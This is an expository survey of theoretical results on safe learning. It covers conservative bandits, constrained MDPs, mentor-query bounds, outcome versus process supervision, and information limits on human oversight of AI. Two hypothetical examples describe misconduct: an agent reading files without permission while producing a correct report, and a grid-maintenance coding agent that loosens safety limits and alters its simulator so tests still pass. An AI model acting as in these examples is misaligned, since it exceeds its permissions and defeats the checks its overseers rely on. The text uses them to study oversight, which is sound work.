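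A stagewise constraint is stricter than either rule because it applies to each round separately, so the learner can't use a surplus from earlier rounds to offset later losses. If the constraint concerns the expected reward of a round, the learner can still explore by randomising. With α = 0.1, it plays the baseline with probability 0.9 and an unknown arm with probability 0.1, which guarantees at least 90% of the baseline's mean. It then tries unknown arms in only a tenth of the rounds, so learning about them takes roughly ten times as long.

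If the constraint applies to the arm played, the learner can never try an arm that might give no reward. An alternative with mean 0.6 would stay untried, and the learner would lose 0.1 in every round, unless a mentor told it which arms were safe. Algorithms for such hard constraints avoid this problem by making additional assumptions. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi et al., 2025) describes methods for problems where rewards depend linearly on an action's known features, so the learner can learn about other actions by trying one. These methods start from a policy already known to be safe, move away from it only where a pessimistic estimate indicates that it is safe to do so, and still keep regret to order √n.

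Ben Yahmed and colleagues study a platform that must earn each of its content providers a minimum revenue. They add up the shortfalls round by round, so a later surplus can't make up for an earlier violation. Their optimistic algorithm has regret that grows only like a power of log n, but its violations are of order √n. Their pessimistic algorithm swaps the two rates. They also prove a lower bound showing that this dependence on n can't be improved in general. On some problems, either the regret or the violations must grow like √n, though the designer can choose which.

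### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one, and developers fine-tune language models on such comparisons. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) applies the budget idea to this setting. In each round the learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available. After every round, the total score of the better item from each pair so far must be at least 1 − α times the total that the baseline item would have earned.

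Comparisons make caution harder because they reveal only differences in quality. Deb and colleagues show that an earlier algorithm's safety test, applied unchanged to comparisons, can lead to regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Falling back on the baseline is also a problem, because a user shown the baseline against itself chooses at random and the learner finds out nothing. Their algorithms instead pair the baseline with an informative item, which is safe because the constraint counts only the better item of the pair.

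In experiments published in October 2026, they ran each algorithm for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems.

| | Linear utilities, α = 0.05 | General utilities, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum allowed score, relative to the baseline | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest average for the unconstrained algorithm | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds it spent below the minimum | about 100 | about 190 |
| Lowest average for the cautious algorithm | 0.991 | 1.014 |
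| Regret of the cautious algorithm, relative to the unconstrained one | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

Always choosing the baseline was also safe, but its regret was 3.5 times the cautious algorithm's in the linear setting and 2.47 times in the general setting.

These multiples are safety taxes, and a better algorithm might reduce them. In both settings, the cautious algorithms stayed well above the required minimum, so they were more careful than they had to be. With looser constraints in the general setting (α of 0.05 or more) or only ten items, the cautious algorithm matched or beat the unconstrained one, so the unconstrained algorithm can't have been the best possible one there. Deb and colleagues prove that caution adds at most a fixed amount to regret in the linear setting, however many rounds there are. That amount grows like 1/α², compared with 1/α for ordinary bandits, and they list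 lower bounds on the regret that caution adds as an open problem.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Unlike in a bandit problem, an action in a Markov decision process (MDP) can change the learner's later options. The MDP has S states and A actions, and each action leads to the next state with probabilities that the learner doesn't know. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the value of a policy is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

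A constrained MDP adds a second reward that measures safety. The learner has to maximise the value of the ordinary reward while keeping the value of the safety reward at or above a threshold b. Both values are expectations, so the constraint applies to the average over many runs.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, count how many samples a learner needs if it can query a simulator for the next state after any state and action. In both versions of the task, its final policy must come within τ of the best reward achievable under the constraint. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's safety value may also fall short of b by up to τ. Under strict feasibility it may not fall short at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

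relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³τ²), strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²τ²).

The relaxed figure is the same as for an MDP with no constraint. The strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

The Slater constant ζ is the margin by which the safest available policy exceeds the threshold b. It matters because a learner with imperfect estimates has to aim above b to be sure of reaching it. If it aims higher by m, it can gain that much safety by following the safest policy a fraction m/ζ of the time. Each use of that policy loses at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the total loss is at most m/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below τ, the learner has to keep m below (1 − γ)ζτ, and it has to know the policy's safety value to about that accuracy. Replacing τ with this smaller error in the unconstrained formula gives the strict one.

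With γ = 0.99, ζ = 10 and τ = 1, the learner must come within 1% of the largest possible value. This requires estimating the safety value to within about 0.1, and it takes about 100 times as many samples as without the constraint. For 20 states and 5 actions, the formulas give 100 million samples for the relaxed task and 10 billion for the strict one. The strict figure would rise to a trillion if ζ were 1 and fall to 400 million if ζ were 50. ζ doesn't have to be known in advance, since the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two from comparatively few samples.

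### Why zero violations takes more data

Vaswani and colleagues explain the lower bound with a task with two actions. The risky action earns 1/(1 − γ) but has a safety value of b − ζ. The safe action earns nothing and has a safety value of b + ζ. The best permitted policy plays each action half the time, which earns 50 when γ = 0.99.

Now suppose ζ is 10 and the learner knows the safe action's value only to within 0.4. Under strict feasibility, it must assume the lowest value in that range, so it plays the safe action slightly more than 51% of the time and earns about 49. The uncertainty of 0.4 therefore lowers its reward by a full unit. With ζ = 1, an uncertainty of 0.04 would lower the reward by the same amount, and removing it would take 100 times as many samples. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner could still play the safe action half the time, because a shortfall of 0.2 is within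 the permitted 1.

The hard family builds this trade-off into a full MDP. From the starting state, the learner can go to any of S + 1 gates. At each gate it can turn towards a safe state, which earns no reward but has a safety value above the threshold, or towards a state that earns one unit of reward per step for as long as the process stays there. All but one of these rewarding states have A actions. The other serves as a reference and has a single action, whose probability of staying is slightly higher than usual.

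In one problem of the family, every other action has the usual probability of staying. In each of the other SA problems, one action has a probability slightly higher than the reference. That action changes the safety value by about (1 − γ)ζτ. Its direct effect on reward is equally small, and an unconstrained learner could ignore it. But staying longer also earns more safety, so the best policy can turn towards the safe state less often, which raises the achievable reward by about τ. The learner therefore has to test each of the SA actions for a difference of size (1 − γ)ζτ.

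The same pattern appears in more recent work on other kinds of MDP. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, score policies by their long-run average reward, without discounting. In their formulas, M is the sum of two time scales. One reflects how much the starting state can affect the total reward, and the other is how long a policy takes to settle down. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that has no simulator and must act through whole episodes of H steps, and they count episodes instead of samples.

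| Setting | Small violations allowed | No violations allowed | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³τ²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²τ²) | 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
| Average reward, simulator (Wei and colleagues) | SAM/τ² | SAM/(ζ²τ²) | 1/ζ² |
| Episodes of H steps, online (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/τ² | SAH⁵/(ζ²τ²) | H²/ζ² |

In each row, the extra factor is the square of the ratio of the largest possible value to ζ. If the safest policy exceeds the threshold by a tenth of the full range, ruling out violations takes about 100 times as much data in all three settings. In the average-reward setting, the upper bounds assume a limit on how variable the rewards are, and the full matching lower bound covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

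*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives an algorithm whose sample requirement grows in proportion to the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility, and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. Going from one constraint to ten would multiply the requirement by 10 in the relaxed case and by 1,000 in the strict case. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so a better one might need far fewer samples.

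Strict feasibility also doesn't require every run to be safe. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues may violate the constraint during training. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all the training episodes, and only the average over this mixture has to satisfy the constraint, so a single policy drawn from it may violate the constraint. In the two-action task, the best "strictly feasible" policy plays the risky action half the time. A designer who needs every run to be safe needs a different constraint, and these bounds don't show how it would affect capability.

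### Learning time and permanent loss

In the conservative bandit, caution only makes learning take longer. The best arm is always at least as rewarding as the baseline, so the constraint allows the learner to play it forever after finding it.

In a constrained MDP, the constraint can also lower the best performance the learner will ever reach. The sample bounds don't include this loss, because they measure error against the best permitted policy. Vaswani and colleagues are comparing sample counts when they conclude that learning with small violations is as easy as learning without a constraint, so the constrained learner may still end up with much less reward.

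In the two-action task with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 10, an unconstrained learner would always play the risky action and earn 100 instead of 50. More data could recover the 1 unit of reward lost to uncertainty about the safe action, but not the other 50 units, which are lost as long as the constraint applies. Letting the safety value fall 1 below the required level would permit the risky action 55% of the time and recover 5 of those 50 units.

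## Proofs about how often an agent must ask or be checked

Under a strict enough safety rule, a learner can't try anything new unless a mentor tells it which actions are safe. A mentor's help takes human time, and so does checking the learner's work afterwards. Researchers have also proved lower bounds on how many questions an agent must ask and on how often someone must check its steps.

### An agent that can ask for help

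Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can cause a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. A round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's value of this product minus the agent's.

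This standard is demanding because an agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without a disaster. The total loss has to shrink to zero, whereas in the bandit problems above it was enough for the average loss per round to do so. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's answers. It never sees its payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was.

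To learn from those answers, the agent needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. If π is the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, if the mentor prescribes a dose for a patient who weighs 70 kg, the same dose should be nearly as safe for a similar patient who weighs 71 kg.

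### Why the questions can't tail off

Even with local generalization, an agent can't become self-sufficient in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1 as T grows. On the worst problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

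The proof divides the range of inputs into m sections of equal length. A coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there. The other action is also perfectly safe at the section's edges, but its payoff falls steadily towards the middle, where it reaches 1 − L/(2m). Because both actions are safe at every edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore reveals nothing about any other. In a section where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and on average it is wrong half the time.

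A wrong action in a random place loses L/(4m) on average. If the agent spreads Q questions over Q different sections, its probability of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about

exp[−(1 − Q/m) × LT/(8m)].

The table shows this probability for a million rounds, 10,000 questions and L = 1.

| Number of sections | Share of sections never asked about | Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
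| 10,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 50% | about 4% |
| 100,000 | 90% | about 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | about 88% |

If there are as many sections as questions, the agent can find out the safe action in every section. If there are as many sections as rounds, each section is so narrow that a wrong action adds very little risk. Even an agent that was wrong in every round would then have at least about an e^(−L/2) chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 61% when L = 1. The number of sections, m, must therefore be between Q and T. Plaut and colleagues set m to √(QT), so T/m equals √(T/Q). This ratio grows without limit when Q grows more slowly than T, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero. That chance is an average over all possible results of the coin tosses, so for any algorithm, at least one set of results gives a chance that low.

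The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and its proof gives much weaker bounds for finite runs. With a million rounds, 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, the published inequalities guarantee only that regret is at least about 3%, while the calculation above gives about 68%. They guarantee a regret of at least 90% only if the agent asks less often than about once every 90,000 rounds.

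The theorem also puts a floor on supervision. An agent that has to stay nearly as safe as its mentor on every problem in this class must keep asking in some fixed share of rounds, however long it has been running. (How many bits people's feedback must carry is a separate matter, with bounds of its own.)

### When the mentor follows a learnable rule

The proof relies on a mentor whose behaviour has no overall pattern, so the agent has to learn the answer for each section separately. A real mentor may be more predictable. If the mentor is a doctor who operates whenever a risk score exceeds some cut-off, the agent only has to learn the cut-off.

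A standard measure of this is the VC dimension of a class of policies, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, while the mentors in the hard family have a VC dimension of m, which grows with T. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can make both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero as T grows, if it knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, their guarantee requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that cut-off rules don't meet.

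Their algorithm combines two rules:

- It keeps a weight for every candidate policy and asks the mentor at random times. After each answer it lowers the weights of the policies that were wrong. In other rounds it proposes the action of a policy drawn according to the weights.
- If the current input is too far from the earlier inputs for which the mentor showed the proposed action, it asks the mentor instead of acting.

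The weights limit how often the agent acts wrongly. The distance rule limits the harm from each wrong action, because local generalization keeps the extra risk below L times the distance. With a million rounds and single-number inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at random in one of every ten rounds. It acts wrongly about 100 times, each adding a risk of about 0.0001, for a total regret of about 0.01.

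For inputs with n dimensions, the agent asks at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions in T rounds, and its regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)). Over a million rounds, that is about 100,000 questions when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. When n = 10, the regret is about 0.5, so an agent that asks in 72% of rounds still has almost no guarantee of safety. The bounds get weaker as n grows because the number of examples needed to cover a space at a given spacing grows exponentially with its dimension.

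These figures are an upper bound for one algorithm, not a lower bound for all algorithms. A later algorithm, from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), asks fewer questions, on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is about 32,000 when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10. Its guaranteed regret is somewhat higher, about 0.03 when n = 1, but the earlier algorithm would still ask about 75,000 questions if it were tuned to allow that much regret.

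### Actions that can't be undone

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes in which some actions permanently close off other states. Regret in the 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, but here an agent that takes a wrong action may never reach the states the mentor would have reached, and regret includes all the reward it loses as a result. Unlike the learners in the work on constrained MDPs, the agent has no simulator or fresh episodes, so it gets only one attempt.

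Without help, no algorithm can guarantee good results when a mistake can be permanent. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

With a mentor, the algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. A wrong action does lasting damage only by changing which state is likely to come next, and the agent can lose at most one unit of reward per round afterwards. If an algorithm's catastrophe regret, summed over T rounds, is at most R for every problem that satisfies local generalization, its total loss of reward is at most (T + 1)R. This bound is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same order as the number of questions. Over a million rounds, again ignoring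 constants, it averages 0.03 per round when n = 1 and 0.53 when n = 10, out of a maximum of 1.

The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. They also note that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could improve them considerably.

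### Checking only the final result

People can also check an agent's work after it is done. Under outcome supervision they judge only the final result, while under process supervision they judge every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict through 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision takes 12 labels per case, and outcome supervision takes one.

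Outcome supervision requires less checking, but a final result may reveal little about an early step. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) measures how quickly this information fades in a chain of H steps. Step t either works properly or is faulty, and all later steps are the same in both cases. Let Δ² be the χ²-divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q, between P and Q, the two possible distributions of the state just after step t. This is about twice the KL divergence when the distributions are similar.

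By the strong data processing inequality, each later step preserves at most a share η of this difference. There are H − t later steps, so at most η^(H−t)Δ² is left in the final result. As with the two coins, the number of samples needed, N, is at least proportional to one over the divergence. Leaving out a constant that depends on the tolerated error,

N ≥ 1/(η^(H−t) Δ²).

Solving for the number of later steps gives the critical horizon:

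H − t ≤ ln(NΔ²)/ln(1/η).

If a step is further from the end than this, N final results aren't enough to determine reliably whether it is faulty. The horizon grows only logarithmically with N, so extra samples help very little. At η = 0.85, doubling N adds only about four steps.

Emadi applies the formula to a semiconductor process with 50 stages, taking Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. At η = 0.85 the critical horizon is about 47 steps, so final tests can't reliably reveal faults in the earliest stages, and the process needs at least one intermediate checkpoint. At η = 0.90 the horizon is 72 steps, longer than the whole process. The formula gives only a necessary condition, so this doesn't establish Emadi's conclusion that final testing is then sufficient. Some steps may keep less than a fraction η of the signal, and a pass-or-fail test may discard part of the rest.

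In long chains, a small change in η greatly changes the number of wafers required. If a step flips the state between sound and unsound with probability p, then η = (1 − 2p)², so η is 0.85 when p is about 3.9% and 0.90 when p is about 2.6%. For a fault 50 steps from the end, the bound requires about 17,000 wafers at η = 0.85 and fewer than 1,000 at η = 0.90. For a fault 100 steps from the end, it requires about 57 million at η = 0.85.

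Emadi shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable in some chains, and that a standard test matches the bound up to a constant in a simple case with two hypotheses. But the bound assumes that final results are the only evidence about whether a step is valid. A person or model that already knows what a valid step looks like can judge the step by reading it. We also don't know η for real reasoning models, so we don't know how fast the signal fades when they reason. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay on simulated chains built with a chosen η.

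### How densely to place checkpoints

Having the model continue from the same point many times gives more evidence about a step, but these continuations tend to share errors. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, W continuations give only as much evidence as W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. Emadi estimated ρ at about 0.49 for a language model solving school mathematics problems, so even an unlimited number of continuations would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. At η = 0.85, this would extend the critical horizon by about four steps.

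A checkpoint helps much more because the signal only has to last until the next check. In the 50-stage process at η = 0.85, one checkpoint halfway reduces the minimum sample for the earliest stages from about 17,000 to about 290. If η is the same at every step, evenly spaced checkpoints are best for the hardest step. If η varies, each checkpoint should go as far along the chain as the available samples allow, which puts more checkpoints where the signal fades quickly.

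Emadi also proves that if the number of samples grows no faster than a fixed power of the chain's length H, the chain needs at least on the order of H/ln H checkpoints, which is almost proportional to its length. This is because the critical horizon grows only like ln H. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and H² samples, the minimum is 2 checkpoints for 100 steps, 13 for 1,000 and 96 for 10,000, so people still have to check only about 1% of the steps in the longest chain.

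### When final results are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from step-by-step labels, up to factors that are powers of H, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour. This seems to contradict Emadi's conclusion.

They assume the outcome is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. The learner has a set of recorded runs, each with only its total reward. It fits a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals. It then labels the steps with these estimated rewards and uses any method designed for process supervision.

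The estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. For example, the function might give one step 0.3 too much and a later step 0.3 too little, and the total would still be right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can do little harm if many different runs pass through the same states. If the errors before a shared state vary a lot from run to run, the later errors can't cancel them every time, because what happens after that state doesn't depend on how the run got there. Some of the totals would then be wrong, and the learner would detect the error.

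The argument works only if the data visit the relevant states and actions often enough. Jia and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, the largest ratio between how often a policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. With N recorded runs, the error in estimating a policy's total reward is at most of order

H^(3/2) × √(C/N),

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The required number of runs is therefore of order H³C/τ² for a target error of τ. For 50 steps, H³ is 125,000, so the "equivalence" could still hide a large practical difference. Jia and colleagues leave open whether such factors can be removed.

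### The role of coverage

The two results differ in their assumption about coverage. Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the data come from choosing at random. If the state records only which choice comes next, every action appears in half of the runs that reach its state, and C is 2. If the state also records all the earlier choices, any particular complete sequence appears about once in a million runs, and C is about a million.

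Language models are like the second version of this task when each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action, because the state then contains all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole runs, which can get exponentially worse as runs get longer. Emadi gives the same reason why the equivalence stops holding in long chains where any step may fail.

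But coverage explains only part of the difference, because Emadi's bound doesn't depend on C and also applies to simple chains that the data cover well. Both results can hold for the same chain because Emadi considers whether anyone can detect a fault at a particular step, while Jia and colleagues consider how much total reward the learner loses. In the semiconductor example with η = 0.85, the inequality that makes a fault 50 steps from the end hard to detect also limits the change in the share of wafers that pass to about 0.4 percentage points, so missing the fault does little harm if only the pass rate matters.

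Outcome supervision can also require far more samples than step-by-step rewards when the learner has to gather its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from outcomes using on the order of H³/τ² samples, multiplied by a measure of how hard the environment is to cover and by the complexity of the functions it has to learn. They also construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. Existing algorithms need about d²/τ² rounds if they see a reward after each step, but every algorithm needs exponentially many samples in d if it sees only the total reward. The learner knows how its actions affect the next state in this task, so the difficulty comes entirely from the missing step rewards.

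How much can be learned about individual steps from outcomes also depends on how closely the two are linked. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the information about individual reasoning steps when a model has learned only from outcomes. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to predict without reasoning, the model predicts it accurately, and the outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct. It is weak when the steps affect the outcome only loosely.

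In the extreme case, an unsafe step doesn't change the result at all. For example, an agent might open files it has no permission to read while preparing a correct report. An agent that respected the permissions would produce the same report, so no number of outcome labels could distinguish the two agents, and someone would have to check their steps.

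## Proofs about how much people must tell the system

When an agent asks a person for help, or a person checks its steps, each answer carries only a limited amount of information. Researchers have proved lower bounds on the number of bits that people must supply, either as ongoing corrections or as a description of what they want. Some of these results limit how well a system can perform, while others only measure the effort of describing a goal.

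### Keeping an unstable system in check

Control theory is the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. A system is unstable if small deviations grow unless a controller corrects them, as when someone balances a broom on one hand. The data-rate theorem applies when the controller of an unstable system learns about it only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits per step. The controller can keep the deviations bounded only if that number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how fast the deviations grow when uncorrected. Tatikonda and Mitter proved general versions of the theorem, and in 2004 Nair and Evans proved one for systems with random disturbances.

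This threshold applies to each individual system, so its proof, unlike that of a minimax bound, doesn't need a worst case over a class of tasks. The threshold holds even if the controller knows everything about the system except its current state.

Suppose a number X doubles at every step, and a controller can then subtract any amount from it. At first the controller has only the information that X lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. Doubling widens the range to 4, and one bit telling the controller which half X is in narrows it back to 2. One bit per step is therefore just enough to keep the range from growing.

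Suppose a bit arrives only every second step. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives a short counting argument that shows why this is too few. Over 20 steps, doubling stretches the range by a factor of 2²⁰, but ten bits can select only 2¹⁰ sequences of corrections. If X was equally likely to start anywhere between −1 and 1, its chance of being in that range after 20 steps is at most 1 in 1,024, whatever rules the sensor and controller follow. After 40 steps, the chance is at most about one in a million.

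In general, a quantity that grows by a factor of *a* per step needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step. If several quantities grow, their requirements add up, so growth factors of 4 and 2 together require more than three bits per step. Quantities that shrink by themselves require none.

Disturbances raise the requirement slightly. Kostina and colleagues study a channel that sends one of m symbols at each step, and prove that m must be at least one more than a rounded down. For the doubling state, this means three symbols, or about 1.58 bits, though an average just above one bit is enough if the number of symbols can vary from step to step. If each disturbance is at most B in size, the range of possible states widens at every step without limit with two symbols, but with three or more the largest possible deviation settles at B/(1 − 2/m), which is 3B for three symbols, 2B for four and about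 1.14B for sixteen.

A controller that measured X perfectly could keep it within B of zero. Limiting the channel to three symbols therefore adds 2B to the largest possible deviation, and no coding rule can avoid this. The theorem directly bounds the loss in performance, which has no limit below the threshold.

### A person as the channel

A human overseer could take the place of the sensor in this theorem if three conditions held:

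- The system's departure from what people want grows by a steady factor per step, whether it is large or small.
- The overseer can see how large the departure is, and the system responds to corrections in a known way.
- The system learns about the departure only from the overseer.

An overseer who approves or rejects the system's work once an hour sends at most one bit per hour. Under these conditions, this feedback could contain only departures that grow by less than a factor of two each hour. We don't know the growth factor for any AI system, or whether a single factor would describe one. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that staying near a point, staying inside a region and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, although similar methods handle all three in linear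 systems.

The third condition is also doubtful. A system that notices some of its own mistakes, or that learned much about human values in pretraining, needs less from the overseer. Kostina and colleagues give an example of how much prior structure can help. A state that grows by a factor of 2.9 normally needs three symbols per step. Two are enough if there are no disturbances and the possible starting points form a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale.

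A constant delay in feedback doesn't change the number of symbols needed for stability, although a ten-step delay multiplies errors in the doubling state by about a thousand. With three symbols, the controller can also keep the system stable when some messages are missing, as long as more than about 63% get through over every sufficiently long stretch.

### When feedback can't identify the goal

A person may instead indicate what they want by giving feedback once. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this as a two-stage channel. The person's wishes first shape a judgement, and the person then expresses that judgement as a rating, a choice or a comment. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about the wishes than either stage lets through. Let C be the smaller of the two stages' capacities in bits, averaged over contexts.

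Cao then applies Fano's method. The hard family contains K possible targets, each with its own correct action. Losses run from 0 to 1. The correct action loses at most r, and any action that fits a different target better loses at least r + Δ. If the target is equally likely to be any of the K, and the system receives one feedback signal about it, then

expected loss ≥ (r + Δ) × [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ K].

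Suppose there are about a million targets (2²⁰), and the loss is 0 for a correct action and 1 for a wrong one. If the person's only feedback is a choice between two answers, C is at most one bit and the expected loss is at least 0.9. A system that knew the target would lose nothing, so the narrow channel has a capability cost of at least 0.9. Like the data-rate theorem, this result bounds lost performance.

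Cao concludes that adding labels can't lower the bound. This assumes that each target comes with a single signal. If the same wishes apply throughout, 19 choices between two answers can carry 19 bits, and the bound falls to zero. The result therefore applies better to a user who makes a new request each time and gives one piece of feedback than to a company's lasting rules of conduct.

The bound can also be very weak. When the task is to rank ten items, Cao measures loss as the share of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings may disagree on only one pair, so Δ is 1/45. Even with no feedback, the lower bound on loss is then only about 0.02, although a system with no information would get half the pairs wrong. A smaller hard family, made of rankings that differ in many pairs, would give a better bound.

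Cao also gives an upper bound on the loss that involves the same capacity. The bound is the average loss on n training examples plus a penalty. However large n is, the capacity limits this penalty only to about √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats. At three bits per signal, this limit already exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so capacity alone doesn't give a matching upper bound.

### Fixing a goal in advance

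Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that pursues a fixed goal with great skill. They study how much a designer must tell it to prevent a catastrophe. The model has a set of possible outcomes, and the designer's true reward function gives each one a value between −1 and 1. Events unfold in three steps:

1. The designer sends a message about the true rewards, and the agent uses it to construct a proxy reward function.
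2. The agent learns its environment, meaning the probability of each outcome under each policy.
3. The agent carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The proxy scores only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. The message could be computer code, a written set of principles or a collection of human choices between pairs of outcomes. In every case, its length in bits is at least the mutual information between the true and proxy rewards. (If the length may vary, the average can be lower, but only by about 23 bits in two million.)

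They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The second, V̄, is the expected reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function chosen without knowledge of the designer's wishes. Such a robot, if superintelligent, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with cases where V̄ is near zero and V₀ is much higher. A catastrophe is an expected reward below a threshold V†, which may lie anywhere from slightly above V̄ up to V₀. If V† equals V₀, doing even slightly worse than the uninformed policy counts as a catastrophe.

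One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, nobody is likely to accept its changes. But suppose its proxy rewards few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could correct either fault after noticing it, but there may be too many possible faults to list in advance.

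### The specification bound

Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

The KL term compares two coins whose chances of heads are V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the reward in the second baseline. The quantity p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that an agent achieves it when the agent knows its environment and aims for that outcome.

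The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the true rewards are independent of what the environment makes attainable.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case first. There is an endless list of outcomes, each safe (reward 1) with probability V̄ and otherwise unsafe (reward 0). Each is attainable with probability p, and all these draws are independent. Let V̄ be 0.01 and p one in a million. The proof then runs as follows:

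1. Give every outcome a random label from one to a million, then draw one label at random. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. This gives each outcome the same chance of being attainable as before.
2. The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw. For each label, the proxy ranks one outcome highest, and the agent will choose that outcome if the label comes up. The proxy therefore makes a million choices in advance.
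3. Without information about the true rewards, each choice is safe with probability 0.01. By the data processing inequality, raising that probability to v takes at least KL(v, 0.01) bits.
4. Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so information about one label doesn't help with another. The bits for all the labels add up.
5. The agent's expected reward is the average of the million probabilities. Because KL divergence is convex, the cheapest way to reach an average of 0.5 is to raise every probability to 0.5.

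KL(0.5, 0.01) is 2.33 bits, so a threshold of 0.5 requires at least 2.33 million bits. This is close to what the designer would actually need, which is about 5.6 million bits. A list of about 700,000 safe outcomes gives the agent roughly an even chance that at least one is attainable, and each outcome takes about eight bits to identify.

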